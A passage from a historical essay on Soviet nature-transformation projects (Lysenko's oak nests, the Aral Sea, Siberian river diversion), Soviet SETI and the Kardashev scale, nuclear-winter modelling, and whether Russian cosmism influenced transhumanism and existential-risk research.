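Lysenko, an agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family, had risen by promising quick results. Around 1929 he claimed that chilling the seeds of winter wheat and sowing them in spring would greatly increase yields. Leading breeders thought the technique promising and advised thorough tests. According to *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019), the authorities ordered farms to start using it in 1931 anyway. By 1935 it was clear that the technique took a lot of labor and made seeds less likely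 to germinate. Lysenko blamed saboteurs. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading geneticist, had at first helped him in good faith. The police arrested Vavilov in 1940, after a complaint by Lysenko and his ally Isaak Prezent, and he starved to death in prison in 1943.

In November 1947 Lysenko published an article denying that members of the same species compete with one another. He based a planting method on this idea, in which workers would sow acorns in "nests", with one group in the centre and four around it in a cross. He expected the seedlings to suppress weeds together, and the weaker ones to die later for the benefit of the rest. Darwin had argued that competition is usually fiercest within a species because its members need the same things. Oak seedlings of the same age do poorly when crowded together on dry steppe because they draw on the same scarce water at the same depth.

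Four biologists at Moscow State University, among them the plant physiologist Dmitry Sabinin, published a reply within weeks. In August 1948, at a conference that Stalin had approved in advance, 8 of the 56 speakers defended genetics. Lysenko then announced that the party's Central Committee had read and approved his report. Three of the eight recanted immediately. Only Joseph Rapoport never recanted, and the party expelled him. Universities dismissed 127 teachers that autumn, 66 of them professors. Sabinin lost his post and later killed himself.

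The Great Plan began two months after the conference, when no forester could safely call Lysenko's method untested. The CIA's *Most Kolkhozes Successfully Initiate the Stalin Plan for the Transformation of Nature*, a translation of Soviet reports, shows that institutes planted the first 831 hectares of nests in 1949. That was about one seven-thousandth of the planned area, a sensible size for a trial. But the reports already described the method as the very best for the steppe, when the oaks were only a few months old.

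In 1949 farms planted more trees than their targets required, and the government forbade newspapers to criticize the campaign. By 1951 about half of the trees planted in 1949 were dead. The botanist Vladimir Sukachev recorded that every nest in one part of the Urals had died. Scientific expeditions reported similar failures, and Oldfield thinks that foresters would probably have returned to local methods if Stalin had lived. After he died in March 1953, the government dropped the whole plan. Josephson reports that workers had planted less than half of the intended area and that more than half of the seedlings had died. Diggs gives an estimated final survival rate of only 10 percent.

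Besides Lysenko's method, an Academy of Sciences report in 1955 blamed badly prepared soil and poor care, and found that trees in the semi-desert could not survive without irrigation. Overworked peasants had to plant most of the belts at their farms' expense and had little reason to look after the trees. Lysenko's error about planting in nests lasted about five years, but he kept the government's support until Khrushchev fell in 1964. His admirers were still publishing books defending him in 2014.

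The historian Stephen Brain, whose book Oldfield reviews, argues that parts of the plan were sound. Stalin's government protected large areas of forest from logging because foresters had persuaded it that forests regulate rivers. Some farms that kept their tree belts got better harvests. A smaller plan that let people who knew the sites choose the trees and methods might well have worked.

### Cotton and the Aral Sea

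The Aral Sea is a salt lake in the desert between Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. It depends on two rivers, the Amu Darya and the Syr Darya. In 1960 it was the fourth-largest lake in the world, and fishermen caught more than 40,000 tonnes a year.

Soviet engineers had been taking water from these rivers for decades. In 1939, 160,000 Uzbek and Tajik farm workers dug the 270-kilometre Great Fergana Canal, mostly with picks and shovels, in 45 days. After 1960 the government expanded the region's irrigated area, mainly for cotton, from about 4.5 million hectares to about 7 million by the 1980s, and in some years almost no river water reached the sea.

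Planners knew that the Aral Sea would shrink. Josephson writes that a Stalin-era canal was to take about a quarter of the Amu Darya's flow, and that its planners must have expected the sea to fall catastrophically. In "Desiccation of the Aral Sea" (1988), the American geographer Philip Micklin reported that Soviet experts had calculated that a cubic metre of water was worth far more on the fields than in the sea. Some experts also expected the exposed salt to harden into a crust that would stay in place. Instead, the wind carries dust, salt and farm chemicals from the seabed over nearby towns and fields.

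By its own standard the policy succeeded, because the country got its cotton. The planners' mistake was therefore more in leaving out things that mattered than in predicting badly. Even Kantorovich's shadow prices would not have corrected this, because nobody had included harm to the lungs of children downwind in the problem.

Few officials who knew the plans would harm the sea spoke up. Aleksandr Asarin, a water engineer at the state's Hydroproject institute, told The New York Times in 2002 that the Politburo had approved the plans and that nobody lower down would have dared to oppose them, even to save the sea. Unlike Vavilov's colleagues, the water engineers risked their careers more than their lives, but that was enough to keep most of them quiet. "The Aral in Crisis", an open assessment by two Uzbek scientists, dates from June 1986, according to *Desiccation of the Aral Sea Texts* in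 the Soviet source archive Seventeen Moments in Soviet History. By then the water had been falling for about 25 years.

In the 1960s the level of the Aral Sea fell by about 20 centimetres a year, but by the 1980s it was falling by more than 80. Commercial fishing had ended by the early 1980s, and by 2007 the sea had lost about nine-tenths of its area.

The damage is partly reversible. In 2005 Kazakhstan finished a dam that keeps the Syr Darya's water in the small northern part of the Aral Sea, where the level rose by several metres and fishing resumed. Decades after the Soviet collapse, the much larger southern part is still mostly desert, because Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan need the Amu Darya's water for farms that support millions of people.

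### Turning the Siberian rivers south

The Soviet answer to the shortage was to bring in water from elsewhere. In 1982 Uzbekistan's Academy of Sciences warned that the region's rivers would soon be fully used and looked to Siberia for help, as Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *The Project Does Not Brook Dilettantism* records. According to Marcy's *Perestroika*, supporters in other places said the water could turn the Soviet Union from a grain importer into an exporter.

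In May 1975, the party ordered work on reversing Siberia's rivers, with the first water due in Central Asia by 1985. *The Soviet plan to reverse Siberia's rivers with 'peaceful nuclear explosions'* (2025) describes one version, in which engineers would use hundreds of nuclear explosions to dig a canal 1,500 kilometres long. They had already tried the method in March 1971, on the route of a related canal west of the Urals, and the results counted against it. Three simultaneous explosions made a crater about 700 metres long, and monitoring stations abroad detected the radioactivity.

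The later design had a main canal 2,550 kilometres long, up to 300 metres wide and 15 metres deep. Fergana, a Central Asian news agency, gives its cost as 32.8 billion rubles and its capacity as 1,150 cubic metres a second. That comes to about 36 cubic kilometres a year, or about 9 percent of the river Ob's flow to the Arctic. Before 1960 the two rivers delivered more than 50 cubic kilometres a year to the Aral Sea. Even if the new canal had lost nothing to seepage and evaporation, and farmers had used none of the water, it could not have refilled the sea. It would have allowed more irrigation in a region where unlined canals already wasted a great deal of water.

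Another part of the scheme would have sent northern rivers to the Volga, partly to save the Caspian Sea, whose level had been falling since the 1930s. In 1980 engineers also dammed off Kara-Bogaz-Gol, a shallow bay where much Caspian water evaporated. The bay dried out within about four years. But the Caspian had already started to rise again in 1978, and by the 1990s it was flooding towns on its shores.

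The debate on the river plan was unusually open. On 10 March 1982 the Soviet press published an article in its favour, "The Calculations Are Convincing", and a more doubtful one, "The Idea Is Intriguing, But …". Scientists warned that sending less fresh water north might affect the Arctic climate. Central Asia Climate Portal's *The project to divert Siberian rivers to Central Asia is being revived* lists seven writers who signed a letter of protest in *Sovetskaya Rossiya*, including Viktor Astafyev and Valentin Rasputin.

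Sergei Zalygin, a hydrologist as well as a novelist, knew more about rivers than any other signatory. In the early 1960s he had campaigned against a dam on the lower Ob whose reservoir would have covered more than 100,000 square kilometres. The government abandoned the dam, and geologists then found some of the world's largest gas fields in the area. Zalygin wrote that the scale of the river plan was supposed to inspire its advocates and "belittle" their opponents.

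In March 1986 a deputy chief of Gosplan told reporters that the country could manage without water from the northern rivers. The Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Drop Plan to Divert Northern River Flow* called this a victory for the writers and a setback for the leaders of Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan. The Politburo formally stopped the project that August, after some work had begun. Nobody punished the objectors, and Zalygin became editor of *Novy Mir*, a leading literary magazine, that year.

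It is hard to tell how much the debate achieved. Fergana says the Politburo's reasons were chiefly economic, and the price of oil, the country's main export, had collapsed that winter. But the government had paid for expensive projects in hard times before. The new leadership wanted to save money, and the critics gave it a respectable reason to do so. They could do this only because Mikhail Gorbachev had begun to relax censorship.

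The mistaken plan to divert Siberian rivers lasted eleven years from the party's order and cost much less than a finished canal would have. Russian politicians and scientists have recently revived the idea, though Goble (2026), in *Unlike in Soviet Times, Siberian River Diversion Now 'More a Political Slogan'*, quotes a Siberian water expert who says it now has less science behind it than in Soviet times.

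### How the errors lasted

Most bad ideas about nature do little harm because people try them on a small scale and give up. Soviet planning made this much harder. A single authority in Moscow made the decisions, so its mistakes were repeated from Ukraine to the Urals. Because every region used the same method at once, few fields were left where a different method could show better results. Officials set targets before trials had finished, and poor trial results then counted as a failure to fulfil the plan. People who reported such results could lose their jobs and, in the 1930s, their lives.

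The results were also slow to appear, as they are with treatments for ageing. It may take ten years to learn whether an oak belt works, and a lake can shrink for twenty before fishermen abandon it. By then the officials who made the decision have usually left their posts, and millions of people may depend on the result. The political scientist James Scott later based a general theory on such failures.

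Other countries have made similar mistakes. Josephson compares the Stalin plan with the remaking of rivers in the American West, India, Brazil and China. Hamblin (2013), in *Was Stalin an Environmentalist?*, writes that Western programs of the time were based on the same belief that scientific advice could bend nature to human will. American engineers also planned to dig canals with nuclear explosions. Some Soviet projects worked as intended. The canal that joined Moscow to the Volga in 1937 still supplies the city with water, and the dams on the Volga still produce electricity. Prisoners built many of these works, and an unknown number died doing so.

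Dictatorship therefore cannot be the whole explanation. It seems to have affected how the Soviet Union dealt with its mistakes more than whether it made them, but democracies have sometimes dealt with theirs badly too. Los Angeles began diverting the river that fed California's Owens Lake in 1913, and by 1926 the lake was dry. Its bed became one of the worst sources of dust in the United States. Although residents could complain, sue and vote, the city did not start large-scale dust control until about 2000. It has since spent more than two billion dollars on a lakebed less than one two-hundredth the size of the Aral Sea in 1960.

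## Soviet work on cosmic civilizations and human extinction

In the early 1960s, Soviet astronomers realized that they might find evidence in the sky about whether civilizations can survive for many thousands of years. Many stars are much older than the Sun, so if civilizations often arise and last, some should be very old and powerful, and astronomers might be able to detect them.

### A book written by mail

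The modern search for extraterrestrial intelligence, or SETI, began with a 1959 paper in *Nature*, in which the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison argued that radio telescopes could pick up signals from other stars. The Moscow astrophysicist Iosif Shklovsky was the first in the Soviet Union to respond. *SETI in Russia, USSR and the post-Soviet space* (Gindilis and Gurvits, 2019) reports that he wrote a magazine article in 1960 and expanded it into a book, *Universe, Life, Intelligence*, for the fifth anniversary of Sputnik in 1962.

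Foreign publishers wanted to translate the book, but Soviet rules made this very difficult. The rules were looser for a book with two authors, so the American astronomer Carl Sagan added many paragraphs of his own, marked them clearly, and published the result as *Intelligent Life in the Universe* (1966). He and Shklovsky worked entirely by mail.

The book discusses whether technical civilizations tend to destroy themselves soon after they learn to communicate by radio. The historian Rebecca Charbonneau (2024), in *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection*, credits Sagan with raising this question, but Shklovsky shared the worry. In 1965 he wrote that "profound crises lie in wait for a developing civilization" and that one of them might be fatal. His examples included the creation of artificial intelligent beings.

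### Two meetings at Byurakan

In May 1964 Soviet scientists met at the Byurakan observatory in Armenia to discuss extraterrestrial civilizations. They needed to know how long civilizations last, because this largely determines how many can be detected. The American astronomer Frank Drake had made lifetime the last term of his 1961 equation for the number of detectable civilizations in the Galaxy. If a new civilization starts broadcasting every ten years and each lasts a hundred years, about ten are broadcasting at any time. If each lasts ten million years, about a million are.

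*From distance(s) to civilization(s)* (Radulescu, 2025) reports that Shklovsky suggested a lifetime of ten thousand years for a civilization. The Armenian space scientist Grigor Gurzadyan asked why he had not chosen a billion, since nobody knew of anything that would set a limit. Vladimir Kotelnikov, who headed the Academy of Sciences' radio astronomy council, accused Shklovsky of destroying civilizations before anyone had begun to look for them. No observations supported either figure, and choosing a billion years instead of ten thousand multiplies the expected number of civilizations by 100,000.

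A false alarm the following year showed how hard it would be to recognize a signal. Nikolai Kardashev, a former student of Shklovsky's, had suggested that a radio source called CTA 102 might be artificial, and that variation in its strength would be a sign of this. In 1965 his colleague Gennady Sholomitsky found that its strength did vary. The Soviet news agency announced the discovery, and dozens of reporters came to a press conference in Moscow. CTA 102 turned out to be a quasar, the bright core of a distant galaxy.

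The second Byurakan meeting, in September 1971, brought together 28 Soviet scientists, 15 Americans and 4 from other countries, according to David Darling's online encyclopedia. Sagan and Shklovsky attended. The participants tentatively concluded that the Galaxy might contain a million technical civilizations, though they recognized that this estimate was subjective. If one new civilization arose every ten years, there would be a million only if they lasted, on average, about thirty times as long as our species has existed.

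Some participants thought about survival and communication together. James Elliot of Cornell University suggested that the two superpowers explode their nuclear arsenals far from Earth, both to signal humanity's existence to other worlds with the X-rays and to get rid of the weapons. The Academy of Sciences of the USSR (1974) published a research program based on the recommendations of both meetings.

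### Kardashev's three types

Kardashev published his scale of civilizations in 1964 in the main Soviet astronomical journal. He wanted to work out how much information a civilization could send across the Galaxy, which depends on its power, so he sorted civilizations by how much energy they use. The last column gives each type's place on a later version of the scale.

| Type | Kardashev's description | Power (watts) | K |
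|---|---|---|---|
| I | Close to the Earth's level in 1964 | 4 × 10¹² | 0.66 |
| II | Harnesses the energy of its own star | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2.06 |
| III | Possesses energy on the scale of its own galaxy | 4 × 10³⁷ | 3.16 |

Kardashev calculated that if energy use grew by 1 percent a year, humanity would reach type II in about 3,200 years and type III in about 5,800. The first figure follows because type II uses 10¹⁴ times as much power as type I, an increase that takes about 3,240 years at that rate.

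The gaps between the types are so large that nearly all of human history fits below the first one. In 1973 Sagan proposed decimal steps, each standing for ten times more power than the last, with type 1.0 at 10¹⁶ watts. Later writers turned his steps into a formula, where P is power in watts:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) ÷ 10

*A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses 2026) gives the world's energy supply in 2025 as 600.3 exajoules, or 600.3 × 10¹⁸ joules. Dividing this by the 31.6 million seconds in a year gives an average of 1.9 × 10¹³ watts. The base-10 logarithm of that number is 13.28, and subtracting 6 and then dividing by 10 gives K = 0.73 on the Kardashev scale.

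Humanity would need about 525 times as much power to reach 1.0, which would take about 630 years at the 1 percent annual growth Kardashev assumed. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) instead extrapolates from the growth rate since 1975 and estimates a date of around 2500. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) finds that Kardashev's assumption diverges substantially from six decades of data. If power use had grown 1 percent a year from his 1964 figure, humanity would now use about 7 × 10¹² watts, well under half of what it actually uses.

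Growth at any of these rates is unlikely to continue unchecked, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Producing 10¹⁶ watts from nuclear fusion on Earth would warm the planet about five times as strongly as doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide. A civilization could avoid this by using sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, or by moving its industry into space.

The scale also leaves out how efficiently a civilization uses energy. Gurses estimates that the energy a computer needs for one logic operation has fallen by a factor of about 500 billion since 1950. People can therefore compute far more with the same energy, but humanity's K has risen only from 0.66 to 0.73 since 1964.

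More seriously, Kardashev's classification omits safety. *Kardashev's Classification at 50+* (Ćirković, 2016) describes a 2007 proposal by Zoltan Galántai to rank civilizations by the disasters they could survive, from those that a local disaster could destroy to those that nothing could. Ćirković objects that astronomers could hardly detect such robustness from a distance, whereas great power should leave visible traces. He also notes that more robust civilizations would tend to have spread further, which brings Galántai's ranking closer to Kardashev's.

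Ćirković is right about what astronomers need, but Galántai's ranking is more useful to anyone worried about extinction. Ancient Rome would score far lower than the Soviet Union on Kardashev's scale, even though Rome could not have started a nuclear war.

### What the silence shows

A type III civilization should be easy to see. If it captured the light of billions of stars, it would have to give off the same energy as heat, and its galaxy would look dim in visible light and bright in infrared. Ćirković is certain that the Milky Way contains no such civilization now and thinks it very likely never has. Yet he cites an estimate that the median age of Earth-like planets is 6.4 billion years, nearly two billion more than the Earth's. Life on many of them has had more than enough time to fill the Galaxy. This is one form of Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why we have seen no sign of other civilizations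 if intelligent life is common. In 2015 American astronomers reported that they had checked about 100,000 other galaxies and found no civilization using more than 85 percent of its galaxy's starlight.

Shklovsky took the silence increasingly seriously. According to Kukharenko's participant report, *Shkola-seminar po probleme CETI* ("School-Seminar on the Problem of CETI"), he said at a Soviet conference in October 1975 that the more scientists learned, the farther away any intelligent neighbours seemed to be. One reason he gave was that many more stars than expected were double or multiple, which he thought made them unlikely homes for life. The next year he published an essay arguing that intelligent life on Earth might be unique, because an advanced civilization should have spread outwards like a "blast wave of intelligence" and astronomers saw no trace of one.

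NG-Nauka (2021), the science supplement of a Moscow newspaper, reports that colleagues who had followed him into the field saw this as apostasy, and that Shklovsky came to call his earlier view "adolescent optimism". In 1985, the year he died, he went further and suggested that intelligence might be an evolutionary dead end, like the overgrown horns or teeth that seem to have doomed some extinct animals.

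Shklovsky's two arguments have different implications for humanity. If civilizations are rare because few planets produce them, the silence is no cause for alarm about the human future. If they are common and soon die, humanity will probably die soon too. Suppose that before looking at the sky, someone thinks it equally likely that civilizations are rare, that they are common but short-lived, or that they are common and long-lasting. Silence is expected in the first two cases. If it has only a 10 percent chance in the third, then after finding silence the person should give about 48 percent to each of the first two and 5 percent to the third. The silence is a reason to worry more about early extinction than before, but not a reason to think extinction a better explanation than rarity.

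Choosing between them requires other evidence. Shklovsky's point about double stars favoured rarity, but it is much weaker now that astronomers have found that planets are common and that some orbit double stars. In "Where Are They?" (2008), Bostrom argued that finding independently evolved life on Mars would be very bad news. It would show that life starts easily, so whatever prevents civilizations from spreading would be more likely to come at a later stage, perhaps one that humanity has not reached. Charbonneau describes such an obstacle as a "great filter" that may lie behind us or ahead of us.

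Kardashev thought Shklovsky was wrong to expect civilizations to expand at all. In *Strategies of Searching for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1980), he asked why a civilization would spread if everything is the same throughout the universe. He pointed out that the parts of a very large civilization would take too long to exchange information, so it might do better to stay compact and merge with others. He expected civilizations to last a very long time, perhaps without limit, because they would always have new problems to solve. But he feared that they might die out from boredom if they soon discovered all the basic laws of nature.

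This explains why a particular civilization might stay at home, but it has to be true of nearly all of them, including any breakaway group that disagrees, because a single exception billions of years ago could have filled the Galaxy. Unsolved problems also give a civilization something to live for without protecting it from war. Kardashev's view was testable, however, because he expected advanced civilizations to use large amounts of energy and give off heat that telescopes could detect. Tsiolkovsky had instead explained the absence of visitors by assuming that higher beings were deliberately leaving the Earth alone.

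### Nuclear winter in Moscow and Washington

By the early 1980s scientists could study one possible cause of extinction, nuclear war, in detail. In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that fires after such a war would put enormous amounts of smoke into the air and block sunlight. Two groups then calculated the possible effects on the climate. One, made up of Sagan and four American colleagues, published its results in *Science* in December 1983, in a paper known as TTAPS after its authors' initials.

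The other group worked under Moiseev at the Soviet Academy's Computing Centre in Moscow. The centre already had a climate model for studying how far people could safely disturb the biosphere, the question behind Moiseev's idea of co-evolution. Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov ran the calculations and published them in 1983.

The Soviet model was three-dimensional and divided the atmosphere into two layers of boxes, each covering 12 degrees of latitude by 15 of longitude. At the latitude of Kyiv, each box measured roughly 1,300 kilometres by 1,100. The model calculated how air, heat and moisture moved between the boxes over about a year, and included an upper layer of ocean that could store and release heat. It had no seasons because the group used the year's average sunlight. The group relied on American estimates of how much smoke the fires would produce.

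The American model had much more detail about smoke and dust, but it represented the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds or oceans. In its main scenario, the superpowers exploded weapons with the combined power of 5 billion tonnes of TNT, and temperatures in the interior of continents fell to around −23 degrees Celsius within a few weeks.

The Moscow group also found that temperatures over northern land would fall by tens of degrees within weeks. Unlike a single-column model, theirs could show that the oceans would cool only slightly and that the contrast with the frozen land would cause violent weather along the coasts. The smoke would absorb sunlight and heat the upper air while the ground froze. Warm air above cold air suppresses the rising currents that make rain, so less rain would wash the smoke out.

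The agreement between the American and Soviet results impressed many people, but it was weaker confirmation than it seemed, because the Soviet group used American smoke estimates and had adapted its atmospheric model from an American one. The two studies supported each other on how the atmosphere would respond to smoke, but if the Americans had overestimated the smoke, the Soviet result would contain the same error. Aleksandrov disappeared in Madrid in 1985, and nobody has established what happened to him.

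Estimates soon became milder and later more severe again. In 1986 the American climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, whose model included seasons and the removal of smoke by wind and rain, found summer cooling about a third as large as the TTAPS figure. In 2007 Alan Robock, Luke Oman and Stenchikov, who by then worked in the United States, used a modern climate model with a much taller atmosphere. In their simulation of a large war, sunlight heated 150 million tonnes of smoke and lifted it above the rain clouds, where it stayed for years. The world as a whole cooled by 7 or 8 degrees and was still about 4 degrees colder than before after ten years.

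In 2022 an international team that included Robock estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people, mostly because crops would fail. The main dispute is still about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. In 2018 scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory modelled a war between India and Pakistan and found much less than Robock's group had assumed. Robock and his colleagues replied that the Los Alamos team had assumed too little fuel in the burning cities.

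None of these studies shows that a nuclear war would kill everyone. Countries such as Australia and New Zealand could probably still grow food, and a few survivors could in principle rebuild. Nuclear winter is therefore a strong reason to expect billions of deaths from a large war, but a weaker reason to expect extinction. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that the American and Russian models had been a great stimulus to him to act. He also had many other reasons to want disarmament, including the cost of the weapons.

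### The trail to existential-risk research

Some researchers who study existential risks, such as human extinction, cite Soviet astronomy directly. The Serbian astronomer Ćirković, for example, quotes Kardashev's definitions in full. In 2008 he and Bostrom edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an early collection in the field, and he listed an affiliation with the Future of Humanity Institute in his 2016 article.

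The clearest link is in *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. In an appendix, "Growing the Kardashev Scale", Ord credits Kardashev by name and adds a type 0, for the smallest civilization, with about 10⁸ watts, and a type 4, for all the galaxies humanity could ever reach. He puts humanity at about 0.55, lower than 0.73 partly because he defines type 1 as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts. This meets the standard for documented influence, but Ord took only a unit of measurement from Kardashev. He uses it to show how much humanity could still achieve and therefore how much it would lose by going extinct, an argument that is not part of Kardashev's classification.

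Research on nuclear winter provides a second link. Stenchikov, one of the two scientists who ran the Moscow model, co-wrote the 2007 study that Ord draws on in his discussion of nuclear war. Based on evidence that includes this study, Ord estimates about a one in a thousand chance that nuclear war will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years.

Sagan's influence is more direct but harder to trace back to the Soviet Union. In his 1983 essay on nuclear winter in *Foreign Affairs*, he estimated that extinction would prevent some 500 trillion lives over the next ten million years, making the stakes about a million times greater than in a war that killed hundreds of millions. Jason Matheny quoted this passage in "Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction" (2007), one of the first papers to compare the value of preventing extinction with that of other ways to save lives. Sagan had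 spent years thinking about the lifetimes of civilizations with Shklovsky, but American astronomers, including Drake, were already studying the question before the two wrote their book. No known document shows that Sagan owed his concern for future people to Shklovsky.

Shklovsky's later pessimism seems to have had less effect. Bostrom's 2008 essay credits its filter argument to an American economist, although Shklovsky had reasoned from the same lack of signs of other civilizations more than twenty years earlier. Ćirković's *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, an early-2000s guide to scientific writing on the far future of the universe, traces the subject's prehistory mainly to British writers such as H. G. Wells, Olaf Stapledon and Haldane. It also names Teilhard as a continuing influence, but no Soviet astronomer.

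There is even less evidence that cosmist ideas reached longtermism through Soviet astronomers. Gindilis and Gurvits give Tsiolkovsky an important place in the early Russian interest in other worlds, and Soviet astronomers certainly knew his name. But they attribute the start of Soviet SETI to Cocconi and Morrison's paper and the excitement over Sputnik. Kardashev and Tsiolkovsky both imagined civilizations that command whole galaxies, but present evidence doesn't establish that Kardashev got the idea from Tsiolkovsky.

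## What later movements took from the cosmists

If cosmist ideas reached longtermism at all, they are more likely to have done so through transhumanism than through Soviet astronomy. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association seven years before he founded the Future of Humanity Institute, and several other early writers on existential risk were transhumanists too. According to New Lines Magazine, transhumanism itself began with Fedorov, and many transhumanists regard him as their founding saint. The magazine names none of them. The evidence for the links that people have proposed varies a great deal:

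| Proposed line | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Vernadsky to Teilhard's circle | Documented influence, in both directions | Teilhard and Le Roy heard Vernadsky lecture in Paris, and Vernadsky later adopted their word "noosphere". |
| Teilhard to Julian Huxley | Documented influence on Huxley's later work; shared source for transhumanism | They became friends in 1946, but both had been building on Darwin for decades. |
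| Any cosmist to the word "transhumanism" | No known link | A French engineer used the word in 1939. |
| Tsiolkovsky to Western rocket pioneers | Shared source, then documented influence | Tsiolkovsky and the German-speaking pioneer Hermann Oberth both read Jules Verne. Oberth heard of Tsiolkovsky only in 1925. |
| The cosmists to Haldane and Bernal | Shared source | Both groups started from Darwin, and some of each from Marx. |
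| The cosmists to Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher | Documented influence for the name; resemblance for most of the ideas | Goertzel called his philosophy cosmism and acknowledged the Russians. |
| Kardashev to longtermist writers | Documented influence, for a unit of measurement | Ord credits Kardashev by name. |
| The cosmists to Bostrom's transhumanism and to longtermism | Resemblance | The main histories and founding texts credit other people. |
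| British eugenics to transhumanism | Documented influence | Huxley was a leading eugenicist. |
| The cosmists to Russian nationalists | Documented influence | The nationalists cite Fedorov and publish journals about cosmism. |

### Teilhard, Huxley and a new word

The most plausible line of influence from Russia to transhumanism runs through Paris, where Vernadsky influenced Teilhard. Teilhard later became a friend of Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism". These connections alone do not show that Huxley's transhumanism drew on a Russian idea.

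The history of the word "transhumanism" does not support this. Dard and Moatti (2016), in *Aux origines du mot 'transhumanisme'* ("On the Origins of the Word 'Transhumanism'"), found it in a lecture that the engineer Jean Coutrot gave at Pontigny, in Burgundy, on 28 May 1939. Coutrot, who wanted experts to organize the French economy rationally, used his new term vaguely. It could mean bringing different psychological types together, the further evolution of humanity, or the sum of all kinds of humanism. Only the second resembles what transhumanists now mean. The Canadian essayist W. D. Lighthall wrote of the "transhumanism" of Saint Paul in 1940, Teilhard wrote of people "trans-humanizing" themselves in 1949, and Huxley used the word in a lecture in 1951. Some histories date Huxley's first use to 1927, but they confuse the first edition of one of his books with the enlarged edition of 1957.

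Coutrot was a friend of Julian's brother, the novelist Aldous Huxley, so the word may have passed from Coutrot to the Huxleys or from them to him. Dard and Moatti do not settle which, and neither version involves a Russian.

Teilhard's ideas did reach these people. After a public reading of one of Teilhard's essays in 1938, Coutrot said he was deeply struck by how closely it matched his own work. But the idea Teilhard took from Vernadsky, that life is a force that shapes the planet, has little to do with redesigning bodies or defeating death. Huxley also rejected cosmism's most far-reaching goal, expansion into space. *Cosmos-Politanism*, Bell and Taillandier's history of transhumanist political thought, quotes his view that journeys to other planets were "possibilities for the remote future only". He thought it fortunate that the Earth was round, because people who cannot spread out forever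 have to learn to live together.

### Haldane and Bernal

Bell and Taillandier trace modern Anglo-American transhumanism to the First World War, the Russian Revolution and Darwinism. They treat the British scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal as its founders.

Haldane proposed in *Daedalus* that people should take control of their own evolution, partly by growing babies in artificial wombs. In "The Last Judgment" (1927) he imagined humanity's descendants on Venus forty million years from now, joined by telepathy into a "super-organism" that does not value individuals for their own sake. In Bernal's *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), people would spend 60 to 120 years in ordinary bodies, mostly dancing, writing poetry and making love. Surgeons would then replace their organs with machinery and connect their brains electrically. The resulting "multiple individual" could live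 almost forever by replacing its members as they wore out. Most people would move to colonies in hollow asteroids, and the Earth might become a "human zoo" whose inhabitants did not know that anyone was watching them.

Much of this resembles cosmist ideas. Bogdanov had also wanted to join people's bodies together, though only by exchanging blood, and Tsiolkovsky had imagined higher beings who kept the Earth as a kind of reserve. Haldane and Bernal also admired the Soviet Union, but they did so because its government promised to organize society scientifically, and there is no sign that either had read a cosmist when he wrote these works. Haldane first visited the country in 1928, after both *Daedalus* and "The Last Judgment" had appeared.

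Shared sources explain the similarity well enough. Darwin had shown that humans came from an undirected process, which readily suggests that humans could direct it. Physicists had predicted that the Sun would die, which suggests that humans would eventually have to leave. Bernal and Bogdanov were also Marxists who expected private property to disappear, and they could easily wonder whether private minds and bodies would follow.

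The British line had plenty of later influence. The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke considered Bernal's book the most brilliant attempt at scientific prediction ever made. In the 1970s the American physicist Gerard O'Neill, who campaigned for space settlements, made a "Bernal sphere" one of his main designs.

### Tsiolkovsky abroad

Tsiolkovsky published his rocket mathematics in 1903, but in Russian journals that few people abroad could read. Robert Goddard, an American, and Hermann Oberth, who was born in Transylvania and wrote in German, worked out the principles independently. Oberth, like Tsiolkovsky, had read Verne as a boy. When Oberth's book on rockets appeared in 1923, Tsiolkovsky reprinted his old paper to show that he had been first.

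Oberth accepted this. He wrote to Tsiolkovsky in 1929 that he regretted not having heard of him until 1925, because knowing his work would have saved much wasted effort. The letter is good evidence that Tsiolkovsky did not inspire the beginnings of Western rocketry, and that by the late 1920s its leading theorist knew and respected him.

People could respect Tsiolkovsky as an engineer without knowing that he believed atoms could be happy, and his rocket equation does not depend on his view that death is an illusion. Admiration for his engineering therefore does not by itself show the influence of cosmism, which matters when writers connect the movement with Elon Musk, the founder of the rocket company SpaceX. In *Lenin Walked on the Moon*, the French philosopher Michel Eltchaninoff asks whether Musk met any cosmists while visiting Russia. Georgetown CERES's *The pseudo-metaphysics of Russian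 Cosmism*, a 2023 review of the book, calls this wild conjecture. Musk has praised Tsiolkovsky and said that SpaceX named a conference room after him, but the company also names rooms after other pioneers of spaceflight.

Gelland (2023) thinks, in *A New Cosmist Moment*, that present-day ideologies of technological acceleration repeat early Soviet patterns and will share cosmism's fate. The cosmists had grand aims but no organization to carry them out, so the Soviet state used the ideas that suited it and discarded the rest. This may be a sensible warning to technologists who depend on governments or large companies for money, but it rests on a parallel and provides no evidence that anyone in California learned these patterns from the Soviets.

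### Bostrom's history of transhumanism

The best place to look for transhumanism's Russian ancestors is *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005), written by a leading transhumanist. Bostrom begins with the Epic of Gilgamesh, whose hero searches for a herb that gives eternal life. He then moves to the Renaissance philosopher Pico della Mirandola, Francis Bacon and the Marquis de Condorcet, who speculated in the eighteenth century that the human lifespan might grow without limit. He quotes Benjamin Franklin's wish to be preserved in a cask of Madeira wine and woken to see America a hundred years later. For the twentieth century, he credits Haldane, Bernal and Huxley.

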